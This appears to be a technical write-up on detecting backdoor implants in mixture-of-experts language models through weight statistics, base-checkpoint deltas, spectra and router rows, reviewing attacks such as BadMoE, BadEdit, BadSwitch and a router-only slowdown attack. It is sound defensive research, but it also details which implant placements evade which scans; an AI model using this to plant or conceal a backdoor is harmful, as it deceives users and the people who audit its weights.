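Removing a few important experts can make a model break down. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 8.7 to 59.9, and the model repeated itself on mathematics problems until it reached the length limit. Removing three random experts made almost no difference. In DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, removing ten experts cut the score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 79% to zero. Five of those ten were shared experts, which a comparison among siblings does not cover.

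Su and colleagues found these experts by running the models and recording the largest value that each expert's down projection produced. An expert counted as a super expert if its value exceeded 99.5% of the others, was at least a tenth of the overall maximum, and came from one of the layers where the model's extreme internal values first form. The three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert reached 64 and the tenth reached 12.

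The mechanism is a side effect of each token's attention weights having to add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Models learn to put the surplus on a token where it does little harm, usually the first one, which researchers call an attention sink. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token. These experts write huge values into the token's vector, which later layers use to identify it as the sink. *Less is MoE* (2026) describes a milder version in Qwen1.5-MoE, where nine neurons have activations at least 23 times the median. Switching off those nine and three others reduced attention to the first token by roughly 70% in the middle layers.

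This complicates forensics because an implant could work in much the same way. A particular input would go to a particular expert, which would produce an extreme output that changes all later computation.

It is less clear whether a scan of the weights alone would flag a super expert. Su and colleagues traced each of the three in Qwen3-30B-A3B to a single weight in its down projection, and removing only these weights was enough to make the model repeat itself. All three weights are in row 940, so the experts write to the same position in the token's vector. Suppose, for illustration, that the rest of the 1.57 million weights in each matrix are random and that the critical weight is 50 times their typical size. The critical weight then raises the matrix's Frobenius norm by 0.08% and its largest singular value by about 6%, but doubles the norm of its row. The largest row norm might therefore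 flag a super expert that the other two statistics would miss.

Super experts stay in the same place across versions of a model. The same three appear in the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the original release and two later versions. This helps when the suspect checkpoint is a modified copy of a public model, because an outlier that already exists in the publisher's release did not come from the modification.

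Su and colleagues also found experts in the last layers that produce extreme outputs but hardly matter to the model. Removing three of them from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity from 8.70 to 8.71. Which experts produced these outputs depended on the text, whereas the super experts were the same across texts. An expert with extreme values may therefore be essential to the model or dispensable, and in neither case are the values evidence of tampering.

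### Experts for rare tokens and languages

The norm of an expert's router row partly reflects how common its tokens are. Chowdhury and colleagues listed the tokens that the router assigned most strongly to certain experts in the first layer of Mixtral 8x7B. The expert with the smallest router norm received fragments of unusual words such as "Oxaziridine" and "Tenochtitlán", while the one with the largest norm received everyday words such as "that", "to" and "in". The researchers also proved, for a much simpler one-layer model, that the router norms of experts for rarer tokens change less during training.

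*Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing* extends the proof to the experts themselves, showing that in a similar simplified model, experts that specialise in common tokens develop neurons with larger norms. If this holds in real models, both ends of the range have an innocent explanation, because a small router norm suggests an expert for rare tokens and a large neuron norm suggests one for common tokens. The token lists come from a single layer with eight experts, so an analyst can treat this as a plausible explanation for an outlier but can't assume it.

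Language has a similar effect. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, fed parallel Hebrew and English texts to the base versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano. In the deepest layers, both models sent Hebrew tokens to a narrow set of experts and spread English tokens more evenly. The pattern for Japanese was much the same. Further pretraining on more balanced text largely removed the concentration, which suggests it comes from a shortage of training data in those languages.

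Some experts may appear unused, even in a model trained with load balancing. *HodgeCover* (2026), another compression paper, needed a special rule for pairs of experts that received no tokens from its sample text, which occasionally happened in Qwen layers with many experts.

Such quiet or specialised experts fit the profile of an implant. Bar Joseph and colleagues measured routing, not weights, but training adjusts an expert mainly through the tokens that expert receives, so one that serves mostly Hebrew has probably ended up with different weights from its siblings. A flag from a single-checkpoint scan is therefore only a lead. Someone has to examine what the expert does to find out whether it handles Hebrew, chemical names or a trigger.

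### How many outliers to expect by chance

Even if all experts were alike apart from random variation, a scan of this size would produce outliers. Under a normal distribution, the chance that a value lies more than three standard deviations from the centre, in either direction, is 0.27%. DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 routed experts:

14,848 × 0.0027 ≈ 40

An analyst who computes a single statistic and flags everything beyond three will therefore get about 40 flags from a perfectly clean model.

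A stricter threshold fixes this. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole scan below 5%, it is enough to divide the 5% among the experts, a method known as the Bonferroni correction:

0.05 / 14,848 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁶

If the scores are normally distributed, the threshold for a single statistic is about 4.65 standard deviations. Using all 19 statistics gives 282,112 scores and raises the threshold to about 5.2. About 760 of those scores would be more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance.

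Correcting for 19 statistics instead of one adds only about half a standard deviation, but this relies on the normal distribution being accurate in its extreme tails, where small departures have large effects. The table compares the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. The figures are for one statistic, with scores in robust units.

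| | Normal distribution | Heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts beyond 3 by chance | 40 | 340 |
| Experts beyond 4.65 by chance | 0.05 | 60 |
| Threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate | 4.65 | 21 |

The two curves are similar in the middle, where nearly all the experts are, so they would be hard to tell apart in a histogram of one layer. But at the threshold meant to produce a false alarm in one scan out of 20, the heavier-tailed distribution produces 60 false alarms per scan.

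We have good reasons to expect weight norms to have heavy tails. Chowdhury and colleagues' outliers make up 4% of Mixtral's experts. The activations that Su and colleagues recorded follow a power law with an exponent below 2 in all three models they fitted. Such a distribution has no finite variance, so counting standard deviations would be meaningless. Weight norms may well have milder tails than activations, but nothing suggests that they are normally distributed.

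The spread is also uncertain because the analyst estimates it from the same experts. With 256 experts, the MAD is typically off by about 7%. If a layer's estimate is too low, all its z-scores are too far from zero. Even with normally distributed values, this estimation error would produce roughly two to three times as many false alarms at a threshold of 4.65, and the increase would be larger in layers with fewer experts.

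A different problem is that the statistics are correlated. Some are correlated by definition, since the stable rank is calculated from the norm and the largest singular value. Others become correlated through training. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) finds that router rows correlate more with the weights of their own experts than with those of randomly chosen ones. In OLMoE, DeepSeek and Qwen models, experts also respond more strongly to tokens with higher router scores. An unusual router norm and an unusual gate projection may therefore both come from the same harmless specialisation.

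The Bonferroni correction remains valid when the statistics are correlated, though it can become too strict. However, agreement between correlated statistics is not independent confirmation, so an expert that looks slightly odd on five of them is not much more suspicious than one that looks slightly odd on one. For example, if an analyst averages five z-scores for each expert, the average has a standard deviation of 0.45 when the scores are independent and 0.92 when each pair has a correlation of 0.8. The threshold for the average therefore has to be about twice as high in the correlated case.

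Taking the threshold from the clean null is safer than using a formula because it requires no assumption about tails or correlations. The analyst records the highest score in each clean model's scan. If the suspect is also clean and comparable to the others, it is as likely as any of them to have the highest score overall. It would then beat 19 clean models by chance one time in 20, which corresponds to the 5% rate. With only five clean models, it would beat them all by chance one time in six, however extreme its outlier is.

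## Comparing each expert with its base version

Subtracting the base checkpoint from a later release removes most of what makes experts hard to compare within a single checkpoint. The difference, or delta, contains only what changed after pretraining. A super expert's extreme weights are present in both versions, so they largely cancel. Suppose tuning changes a matrix by 3% of its norm, and an implanter adds an unrelated change of 1%. The addition raises the norm of the full matrix by about 0.005% and the norm of the delta by 5.4%.

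### Measuring the change

The basic statistic is the relative delta norm, which is the size of the change as a fraction of the size of the original matrix:

d = ‖W(later) − W(base)‖ / ‖W(base)‖

The analyst computes the relative change d for each of an expert's three matrices. To get one number for the whole expert, the analyst sums the squared norms across the three matrices in both the numerator and the denominator before taking the square roots. An expert with unusually small weights can have a high d even if it changed no more than the others, so it helps to record the norm of the delta as well.

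*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares the weights in thirteen pairs of released dense models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the change was 1–13% of the size of the weights. In models trained further on code or mathematics, the change was about as large as the weights.

The delta's singular values σ₁, σ₂, … (its spectrum) show how the change is spread over directions. The strongest direction accounts for σ₁²/‖ΔW‖² of the squared norm, which is one divided by the stable rank.

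Whether a weight change looks structured depends on how the analyst summarizes its spectrum. Altaf fine-tuned a small Qwen model on instructions and counted the singular values of the weight change that were at least 1% of the largest. The count was 97% of the maximum, against 99.6% for pure noise, so the change looked almost structureless. But its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results are correct, because the change had a few strong directions and many weak ones. A compact implant adds a strong direction, which the largest singular value and the stable rank can reveal but a count will miss.

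An analyst cannot tell from the spectrum whether they have the right base. Altaf found that the instruction-tuned release of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main revision of its published base, and that the matching base was on a separate branch of the download page. The difference between the two unrelated models still looked like a fine-tuning update, with a stable rank of 0.077 of the maximum, compared with 0.080 for the correct pair. Cosine similarity between the weights is a better check, since it was at least 0.99 for all seven matching base and instruct pairs.

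### What ordinary post-training does to experts

During training, each token directly adjusts only the experts that process it. *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that, for one token in one layer, the gradient that determines how an expert's weights change is proportional to the expert's routing weight if the router chose that expert, and zero otherwise. Experts that process more tokens should therefore tend to move further from their base weights.

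An expert's weight change probably grows less than proportionally with the number of tokens it receives. If every token pushed the weights in the same direction, twice as many tokens would produce twice the change, but if the pushes were random, the change would grow by only 41%. AdamW, a common optimiser, weakens the relationship further because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. An expert with small gradients can therefore still take steps of normal size, though these steps are likely to be noisier and to cancel one another more.

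All this is a prediction, since nobody seems to have published the delta norms of individual experts in a current language model. There is good evidence for one part, that tuning data reaches experts very unevenly. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) fine-tuned two small mixture-of-experts models on three tasks and found that adapting only the quarter of routed experts each task used most worked about as well as adapting all of them. Japanese tokens also crowd into a few experts in the deepest layers. Bar Joseph and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left most of this crowding in place, so Japanese examples in the tuning data would probably keep adjusting the same few experts.

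Research on pruning, which removes experts to save memory, comes closest to measuring how much each one changed from its base version. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Provably Effective Method for Pruning Experts in Fine-tuned Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, proved for a simplified classifier that the norm of an expert's router row changes more if the expert learns features relevant to the task. Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, applied the idea to Mixtral 8x7B by tuning the router lightly and removing the half of the experts whose routers had changed least. The model then scored 27.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with roughly 16% when they chose experts by magnitude or at random. The change contained information that the size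 of the weights did not, which is encouraging for forensics. It also means that a large change in a router row is normal for an expert that matters to the tuned task.

Most of the change seems to come from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Zhou and colleagues ranked the experts in two open model families, OLMoE and Instella, by how much they contributed to the output. The correlation between the base and fine-tuned rankings was 0.99 for OLMoE and 0.91 for Instella, and the rankings hardly changed after that. They measure each expert's importance rather than how much its weights changed, but Altaf's measurements of the dense OLMo 2 1B fit the same pattern. Supervised fine-tuning changed that model's weights by 9.8% of their size, while preference training and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than 0.5%.

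Reinforcement learning can leave most of a model's weights unchanged. This has been measured on mixture-of-experts models, but only across whole models, not for individual experts. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-V3's base with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from it by reinforcement learning alone. They found 86.0% of the weights unchanged, counting two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the spacing between bfloat16 values grows with the size of the weight. With a test that allows for this, they found 91.7% of the weights unchanged between Qwen3-30B-A3B and a version trained by reinforcement learning. In dense models, supervised fine-tuning left only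 0.6–18.8% unchanged.

The experts hold about 95% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's parameters and 97% of DeepSeek-V3's, so these totals limit how much the experts can have changed. By these tests, between 91% and 97% of the Qwen expert weights and between 85% and 89% of the DeepSeek ones must have stayed the same, whatever happened in the rest of the model. The totals do not show whether the changes were spread evenly over the experts, so the share of changed weights in each expert is a useful extra statistic for a release trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

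A weight can look unchanged because training changed it by too little to survive rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared because these changes became large enough to store. DeepSeek's FP8 files have coarser steps than bfloat16, so rounding can hide even more changes in them.

The share of weights that change also depends on the training method and how long training lasts. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports visible changes in 93% of weights after supervised fine-tuning, 46% after on-policy distillation (in which a model learns from a teacher's assessment of its own outputs), and 28% after reinforcement learning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning changes more weights as it continues. An analyst therefore can't assume that a heavily trained 2026 release will have as many untouched weights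 as R1-Zero.

### Adjusting for siblings, traffic and history

An expert's relative delta norm means little without comparing it with those of the other experts in its layer. The robust z-score used for a single checkpoint also works here, preferably on the logarithm of d, so that twice the median and half the median count as equally far from it.

If the analyst knows roughly how many tuning tokens each expert received, a line fitted across the layer can remove the effect of traffic:

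log dᵢ = a + b log tᵢ + eᵢ

Here tᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, and eᵢ is the part of its movement that traffic does not explain. The z-score then uses eᵢ instead of dᵢ. If the fitted slope b is 0.5, an expert with four times the usual traffic should have twice the usual delta, so a doubled delta is unremarkable in that expert but more interesting in one with ordinary traffic. The fit needs many experts, so it suits DeepSeek-V3 better than Mixtral.

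Publishers rarely release their tuning data, so analysts usually have to estimate the traffic to each expert by running the model on similar text. The estimate depends on which text they choose. In *Dynamic Data Mixing Maximizes Instruction Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens reaching each expert from four collections of chat, general instructions, mathematics and code, and used the differences in these counts to decide how much of each collection to train on.

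Traffic measured on the base is also only approximate. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) finds that ordinary supervised fine-tuning significantly changes the routing, while an alternative method barely changes the routing but changes the experts' outputs more. Counting each expert's tokens in both checkpoints at least shows which experts gained or lost traffic.

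Some developers train experts unequally on purpose. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes a method that trains experts separately on different domains, such as tool use, and then combines them in one model. In such a model, one expert's weights may have changed much more than the others' for a benign reason, which the developer's documentation may explain.

The analyst can also compare successive releases by dividing each expert's delta, at each step from one release to the next, by the median delta in its layer. An expert that always receives a lot of traffic should have a high ratio at every step. An expert whose ratio is ordinary at the first step and extreme at the second deserves a closer look, though a new language or subject in the training data could also cause the change.

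An implant is easier to detect if it was added during a stage that otherwise changed the weights very little. Suppose the implant's norm is 1% of the weights' norm. Adding it during a fine-tuning stage that changes the weights by 9.8%, as in OLMo 2, would raise the norm of the delta by only 0.5%, while adding it during a later stage that changes them by half a percent would more than double the norm. This check is possible when developers publish every stage, as OLMo's do. If they publish only the base and final models, the changes from the large stage hide those from the small ones.

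### A worked example

As in a single checkpoint, the spectrum can reveal implants that barely affect the norm. Take a gate matrix of DeepSeek-V3, with 2,048 rows and 7,168 columns, and suppose that ordinary tuning changes it by a delta of norm F that looks like random noise. The singular values of such a matrix stop at a sharp edge:

F × (√2,048 + √7,168) / √(2,048 × 7,168) ≈ 0.034 F

The implanter now adds a change in a single direction with a size of 0.3F. It has the form 0.3F × uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length one. The 7,168 numbers in v describe the input that the change responds to, and the 2,048 numbers in u describe how strongly it affects each neuron. The squares of the two sizes add, so the new norm is:

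F × √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.044 F

The norm rises by only 4.4%, which is easy to miss if the norms of the experts in the layer differ by more than a few percent. But the largest singular value rises from 0.034F to 0.301F, nearly nine times the edge.

Weaker implants produce lower peaks, and below a certain strength there is no peak at all. Mathematicians call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains it for data that vary more in one direction than in others, where the largest eigenvalue separates from the noise only if the extra variation exceeds a critical value. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) covers rectangular matrices such as these. For Gaussian noise, the critical size is:

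F / (2,048 × 7,168)^¼ ≈ 0.016 F

If ordinary tuning changes the matrix by 3% of its norm, this is about 0.05% of the norm. The table gives theoretical values for implants of different sizes. Its last column shows how closely the strongest input direction in the delta matches the implant's v, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Size of implant | Rise in norm | Largest singular value | Match with v |
|---|---|---|---|
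| 0.01 F | 0.005% | 0.034 F | about 0 |
| 0.02 F | 0.02% | 0.035 F | 0.51 |
| 0.03 F | 0.05% | 0.040 F | 0.77 |
| 0.05 F | 0.1% | 0.056 F | 0.91 |
| 0.1 F | 0.5% | 0.103 F | 0.98 |
| 0.3 F | 4.4% | 0.301 F | 0.997 |

At 0.02F the implant is above the threshold, but the peak is only 2% higher than the edge and its direction is a poor indicator of the input. From about 0.05F, the peak is clear and its direction is usable. Rounding noise adds to F, so coarse number formats raise all these limits.

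### Why clean models also have peaks

The worked example's weak point is its assumption that an ordinary delta resembles noise. When Altaf fine-tuned two small dense models on harmless instructions, the strongest direction held an average of 4.2% of the squared norm in one and 8.3% in the other, compared with about half a percent for noise. The implant in the example holds 0.09/1.09, or 8.3%, of the squared norm, so a clean fine-tune can have as sharp a peak as the expert with the implant.

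If an ordinary delta already has a direction of size 0.2F (about 4% of its squared norm), an implant of size 0.3F is only 1.5 times as strong. An implant of size 0.1F would not stand out from the other values in the upper part of the spectrum.

Weight updates in released models are also concentrated in fewer directions than noise would be. In all thirteen of Altaf's pairs, the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise, and each update had tens to hundreds of directions beyond the noise edge. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) examined how reinforcement learning on code changed the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model. The ten strongest directions held 10–19% of the change's squared norm in each layer. In a noise matrix the size of a DeepSeek-V3 expert matrix, they would hold about 1%.

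The height of a peak is also weak evidence of what the model learned. Altaf trained one copy of a model on preference data, which marks the better of two answers, and another on the same data with half the labels swapped, which left nothing consistent to learn. The two updates had nearly the same size and shape. The sharpest peaks came from training on Wikipedia text with its words in random order, where one direction accounted for 9% of the squared norm in one model and 21% in the other.

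The pattern of changed weights can also create a peak. *The Path Not Taken* found that reinforcement learning tends to change weights in bands of rows or columns. If random changes fall in only a tenth of the rows of the example matrix, the edge moves from 0.034F to about 0.08F, even though the changes have no other structure.

All these measurements come from dense models. An expert's delta may be more concentrated because the expert sees a narrower range of tokens, but published measurements do not settle this.

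It therefore makes more sense to compare a real expert with the other experts in its layer than with the noise edge. The comparison should cover both the strongest direction's share of the squared norm and the direction itself. If most of the experts share a strong direction, it probably comes from something the whole layer learned during tuning, such as the chat format, but one that appears in a single expert needs another explanation.

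Other fine-tunes of the same base can help, and they are also natural to use for calibration. Altaf measured how much the 16 strongest output directions of two updates overlapped, with identical sets scoring 1 and random ones 0.02–0.04. Updates from different kinds of text scored 0.12–0.22, so some directions recur even when the training data differs. *Sparsity Curse* finds that this sharing is typical of supervised fine-tuning, while separate reinforcement-learning runs move the weights in different directions. A direction that no other run shares is therefore less suspicious in a model trained by reinforcement learning.

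Another useful check is whether the peak follows a direction that was already strong in the base matrix. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning mainly amplifies the largest singular values of the weights and leaves the others nearly unchanged, which would produce a peak along such a direction.

### Finding out what a peak responds to

If a peak still looks unusual, its direction may indicate which inputs it responds to. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* explains why. When an expert processes a token with vector x, the gradient for every row of its gate and up projections is a multiple of x. These rows therefore move along the vectors of the tokens the expert processes, and the strongest input direction of the delta, v, is roughly a mixture of the vectors that contributed most to the updates.

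The simplest test computes the cosine similarity between v and every token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so strongly negative values count as matches too. For a random direction, the best match among DeepSeek-V3's 129,280 tokens would have a similarity of around 0.05. Real embeddings share common directions, which can raise this chance level.

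Embeddings become less suitable with depth, because each layer changes the token's vector. In DeepSeek-V3 the first three layers are dense, so even the first experts never receive a plain embedding. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, solves this by running the trusted base model on each token after five neutral sentence openings, recording the vector that reaches a given layer and averaging the results. The analyst never runs the suspect model and, for an early layer, needs to load only the layers before it, which in DeepSeek-V3 take under 12 gigabytes each.

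With these vectors, the analyst can skip the singular values and measure how strongly the delta responds to each token:

response of token k = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

This can detect weaker implants than the spectrum can, because it tests a list of known directions instead of searching all possible ones. In the worked example, an implant of size 0.01F is below the BBP threshold. But if its v points exactly along one token's vector, the response to that token is 31% above the noise level when all vectors are scaled to the same length. Random variation in the response is only about 1.6%, so the token would stand out clearly even among 129,280 candidates. A v that matches no single token, such as one for a phrase or a topic, would be harder to find.

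In real deltas, most of the variation between tokens is unrelated to a trigger. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the responses in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base. He therefore scores each token by how far its response exceeds the average in clean fine-tunes. In one example, the trigger phrase was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. His models were small and dense, and he combined scores from attention and feed-forward matrices, so the result does not show how well the method works on a single expert.

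The router provides another clue, because a token can activate a change in an expert only if the router sends it there. For each token vector, the analyst can compute the router's scores for all the experts in the layer and check whether the flagged one would be among those chosen. The best candidates are tokens that both reach the expert and produce a strong response. This would have been easy in *OpenMoE* (2024), an early open model, because a given token went to the same expert regardless of context. For example, "has" and "had" shared one expert, and "will" and "would" shared another. In models where context affects routing more, a token tested after five short openings may go to a different expert in a real conversation.

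The analyst can also compare v with the expert's router row. The gradient for a chosen expert's row is also a multiple of x, so ordinary training pushes the row and the expert along the same token vectors. A high similarity suggests that the change responds to the expert's usual inputs. If the similarity is low, the change responds to something else, possibly a trigger or a subject that is new in the tuning data. If the change in the router row points along v, tuning probably altered both which inputs reach the expert and how the expert responds to them.

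How well this works depends on how the developer balanced the experts' load. The common method adds a penalty for uneven use, which pushes every expert's router row along every token's vector, even when the router didn't choose that expert. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* compares two models that were trained identically except for the balancing method. The average similarity between router rows was 0.57–0.63 with the penalty and 0.13–0.32 with the adjustment method that DeepSeek-V3 mainly uses. For a model trained with the penalty, subtracting the layer's average router row before comparing rows should help.

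A reading that points to a specific token can still have an innocent explanation. Instruction tuning often introduces special markers, for example to separate the user's message from the reply or to call a tool. Like a trigger, such a marker is rare or absent in pretraining and switches on a particular behaviour. The analyst should look up the model's special tokens before treating a match as suspicious.

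Correctly reading a trigger from the weights may not reveal where the implant is. When Khilar restored every matrix he had scanned to its base value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The scanned weights contained a trace of the trigger, but the model did not need them to produce the payload.

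## Where known implants sit in a mixture-of-experts model

A scan of the routed experts can only find an implant that changes some of those experts. One published implant in a mixture-of-experts model changes two experts, another changes all the experts in a layer, and others change the router or the attention matrices instead. These implants all come from research papers or a public contest, so they don't show where a real attacker would be most likely to put one.

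### Two experts in one layer

Wang and colleagues' BadMoE attack best fits the idea behind per-expert forensics. It changes two routed experts in one layer, usually ones the target task seldom uses, along with the attention matrices. The router and all other experts keep their original weights.

The researchers tested the attack on Mixtral 8x7B, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE with six tasks, including sorting film reviews and news stories and answering general instructions. The payload was a fixed label, such as "Positive" for any review, or a fixed phrase, such as an insult or a refusal. The attack success rate was above 98% in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and task. It was lowest for recognising emotions in tweets, at 62% in Mixtral, 76% in OLMoE and 93% in DeepSeek-MoE. On ordinary inputs, average classification accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points lower than in a model fine-tuned on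 the same data without the implant.

An analyst with the clean base would find the altered experts easily. In Mixtral, 254 of the 256 experts are identical in both checkpoints, as are 1,726 of the 1,728 in DeepSeek-MoE. Their deltas are exactly zero if the attacker kept the number format. The layer's median and MAD are usually zero too, which leaves the robust z-score undefined, but checksums alone are enough to rule out all but two experts.

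Wang and colleagues compared experts this way in a Mixtral model with an implant in experts 6 and 7 of layer 12. The parameters of those two experts had changed the most, but the size of the change did not show that it was malicious. The researchers also ran matching fine-tunes that trained the same parts of the model on clean data only. The implant produced the larger change in just three of six settings, and the median ratio between the two changes was 1.001.

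The two experts stood out because the attackers had frozen the others, but honest developers also freeze experts. *MoE-Sieve*, for example, adapted only the quarter of experts that each task used most. BadMoE, by contrast, normally picks experts the task seldom uses. If the only altered experts in a news classification model rarely process news, the changes are harder to explain as honest tuning than changes to the busiest experts would be.

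Low usage is not a very dependable clue, because the attack also works with heavily used experts. On news classification in Mixtral, it succeeded 100% of the time with the most-used pair and 99.6% with the least-used. When the task was to insert an insult, the most-used pair did worse, with 84.5% against 97.8%. The researchers also tested two OLMoE experts that ranked 55th and 35th by usage among the 64 in their layer on general instructions, but first and second on summarising dialogues, where they processed 72% and 55% of the tokens. The implant worked on 499 of 500 triggered instructions, and the summaries were as good as the clean fine-tune's.

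Layer depth is no better a guide to where an implant sits. For two classification tasks in Mixtral, the researchers tried seven layers between 4 and 28, and the attack success rate was above 98% in all of them. The implant also didn't need to be concentrated in a few experts. When the researchers tuned all the experts instead of two, the insult appeared in 96% of triggered cases in Mixtral and nearly 100% in OLMoE, about the same as before. A model altered this way would have no unaltered experts to compare with the altered ones.

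Even in the concentrated version, the two experts did not contribute equally. In DeepSeek-MoE, one expert's outputs were about 15 times as large on triggered prompts as on clean ones, while the other's were only a tenth larger. In the other two models, one expert's outputs grew to about five times their clean size in OLMoE and about twice in Mixtral, while the other expert's did not grow. The payload depended on the pair, since it disappeared when the researchers restored both experts' clean weights, but two experts with similar deltas can still play very different parts in an implant.

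This assumes a third party who started from a public model. If a publisher placed the same implant during instruction tuning, every expert would have a delta, and the analyst would have to distinguish the altered pair from 254 others that had also changed. BadMoE changes the experts about as much as a short fine-tune does, and full instruction tuning would probably change them much more. The implant might then barely raise the norm, as in the earlier worked example, and the analyst would have to rely on the spectrum.

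### All experts in a layer, or a group in every layer

Wang and colleagues compared BadMoE with two other attacks that they had adapted to the same models. BadEdit was designed for dense models and edits their feed-forward weights directly. The adapted version changes the down projection of every routed expert in one layer, which is eight matrices in Mixtral and 64 in each of the other two models. BadSwitch, from *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), builds the implant around a group of experts in every layer.

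The table gives the range of attack success rates over the six tasks, as Wang and colleagues measured them.

| Attack | Experts it targets | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMoE | Two in one layer | 62–100% | 76–100% | 93–100% |
| Adapted BadEdit | All in one layer | 66–100% | 0–95% | 0–58% |
| Adapted BadSwitch | A group in every layer | 0–8% | 0–16% | 0–9% |

Comparing sibling experts is a poor way to find the BadEdit implant because all of them have changed, so their z-scores could look ordinary. The whole layer would stand out instead, so it is worth comparing each layer's median delta with those of neighbouring layers. Within each expert, the implant changes the down projection but not the gate or up projection. Ordinary training adjusts all three, so the ratio between their deltas is another useful statistic.

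This footprint also weakens the assumption that a strong direction shared by most of a layer's experts comes from ordinary tuning. BadEdit changes all the experts to implant one payload, so their deltas may well share an output direction. An analyst should therefore check what a shared direction responds to before dismissing it.

Ordinary testing would have exposed the Mixtral version first. Its accuracy fell to 52% on clean film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and to 32% on news stories with four possible topics, where guessing gives 25%. DeepSeek-MoE lost at most about two and a half points of accuracy, but its implant worked in only 28–58% of cases on the classification tasks and hardly at all on the other tasks.

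BadSwitch should leave a different pattern. Its group has 18 of the 64 routed experts in each layer of DeepSeek-MoE, and 12 of 60 in Qwen1.5-MoE. During the final stage of training, text with the trigger goes only to the group, while ordinary text can go to any expert. Half of the examples contain the trigger. DeepSeek-MoE chooses six routed experts per token, so with balanced routing an expert in the group would process about 21% of all tokens and one outside it about 5%. If an expert's delta grows with the square root of its traffic, deltas inside the group would be roughly twice as large as those outside. This prediction is based on the training procedure and not on measured deltas, but it suggests looking for two clusters of values in each layer as well as single outliers.

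The robust z-score can flag the wrong experts. In the Mixtral version that Wang and colleagues tested, the attack targets six of the eight experts in each layer. The median then falls among the targeted experts, so the two experts that were not targeted look unusual.

Zhao and colleagues report much higher success than the table shows, with 90–100% on classification and 53–100% on text generation. Routing probably explains the gap. Their method confines triggered inputs to the chosen group of experts when the model is in use, but Wang and colleagues tested the weights with ordinary routing, which mostly sends those inputs elsewhere. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Wang and colleagues propose a rival attack and had to adapt BadSwitch to their models. A rule that recognises the trigger and restricts the routing has to be in the software that runs the model, so a scan of the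 weights would not find it. If a checkpoint comes with its own code, the analyst should read that too.

### Only the router

An implant can also leave every expert untouched. In *Trigger the Straggler*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) slowed down Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE by changing only their routers, an attack they call load hijack. Large models usually run on several GPUs, each holding some of the experts, and a layer finishes only when the busiest GPU does. The trigger makes the router send nearly all tokens to experts on the same GPU, so the others have to wait.

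With the trigger, between 92.3% and 95.6% of token assignments went to the chosen experts, depending on the model and the text. Without it, those experts' share stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the clean model's. When the researchers ran Mixtral on four GPUs, triggered traffic raised the 99th-percentile wait for the first token by 43% and cut the number of tokens processed per second by 14%.

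All the expert matrices are identical to the originals, so their norms, spectra and deltas contain no trace of the implant. Only statistics on the router rows could expose it. Scanning the routers takes very little compute, since in DeepSeek-V3 they have about 106 million parameters in total, or 0.016% of the model.

The chosen experts have to be on one GPU, which could leave a recognisable pattern. In the Mixtral test, they were experts 6 and 7 in every attacked layer. Expert numbering is arbitrary, so the same numbers are unlikely to stand out in layer after layer after ordinary training. An analyst can therefore look for the pattern by averaging each position's z-scores over all layers. For example, if the router rows of experts 6 and 7 are one standard deviation above the mean in each of Mixtral's 32 layers, no single layer looks odd. But if the layers are otherwise independent, the 32-layer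 average has a standard deviation of only 0.18, so these two positions are 5.7 standard deviations above the mean.

Zhang and colleagues measured where tokens went, not how much each row changed, so the pattern in the rows may be weaker. The training could also have lowered the other experts' scores instead of raising those of the chosen two. A change in the altered Mixtral's perplexity would have been easier to notice, since it rose from 9.1 to 12.2 on ordinary web text, although accuracy on two standard benchmarks dropped by only 0.4 points.

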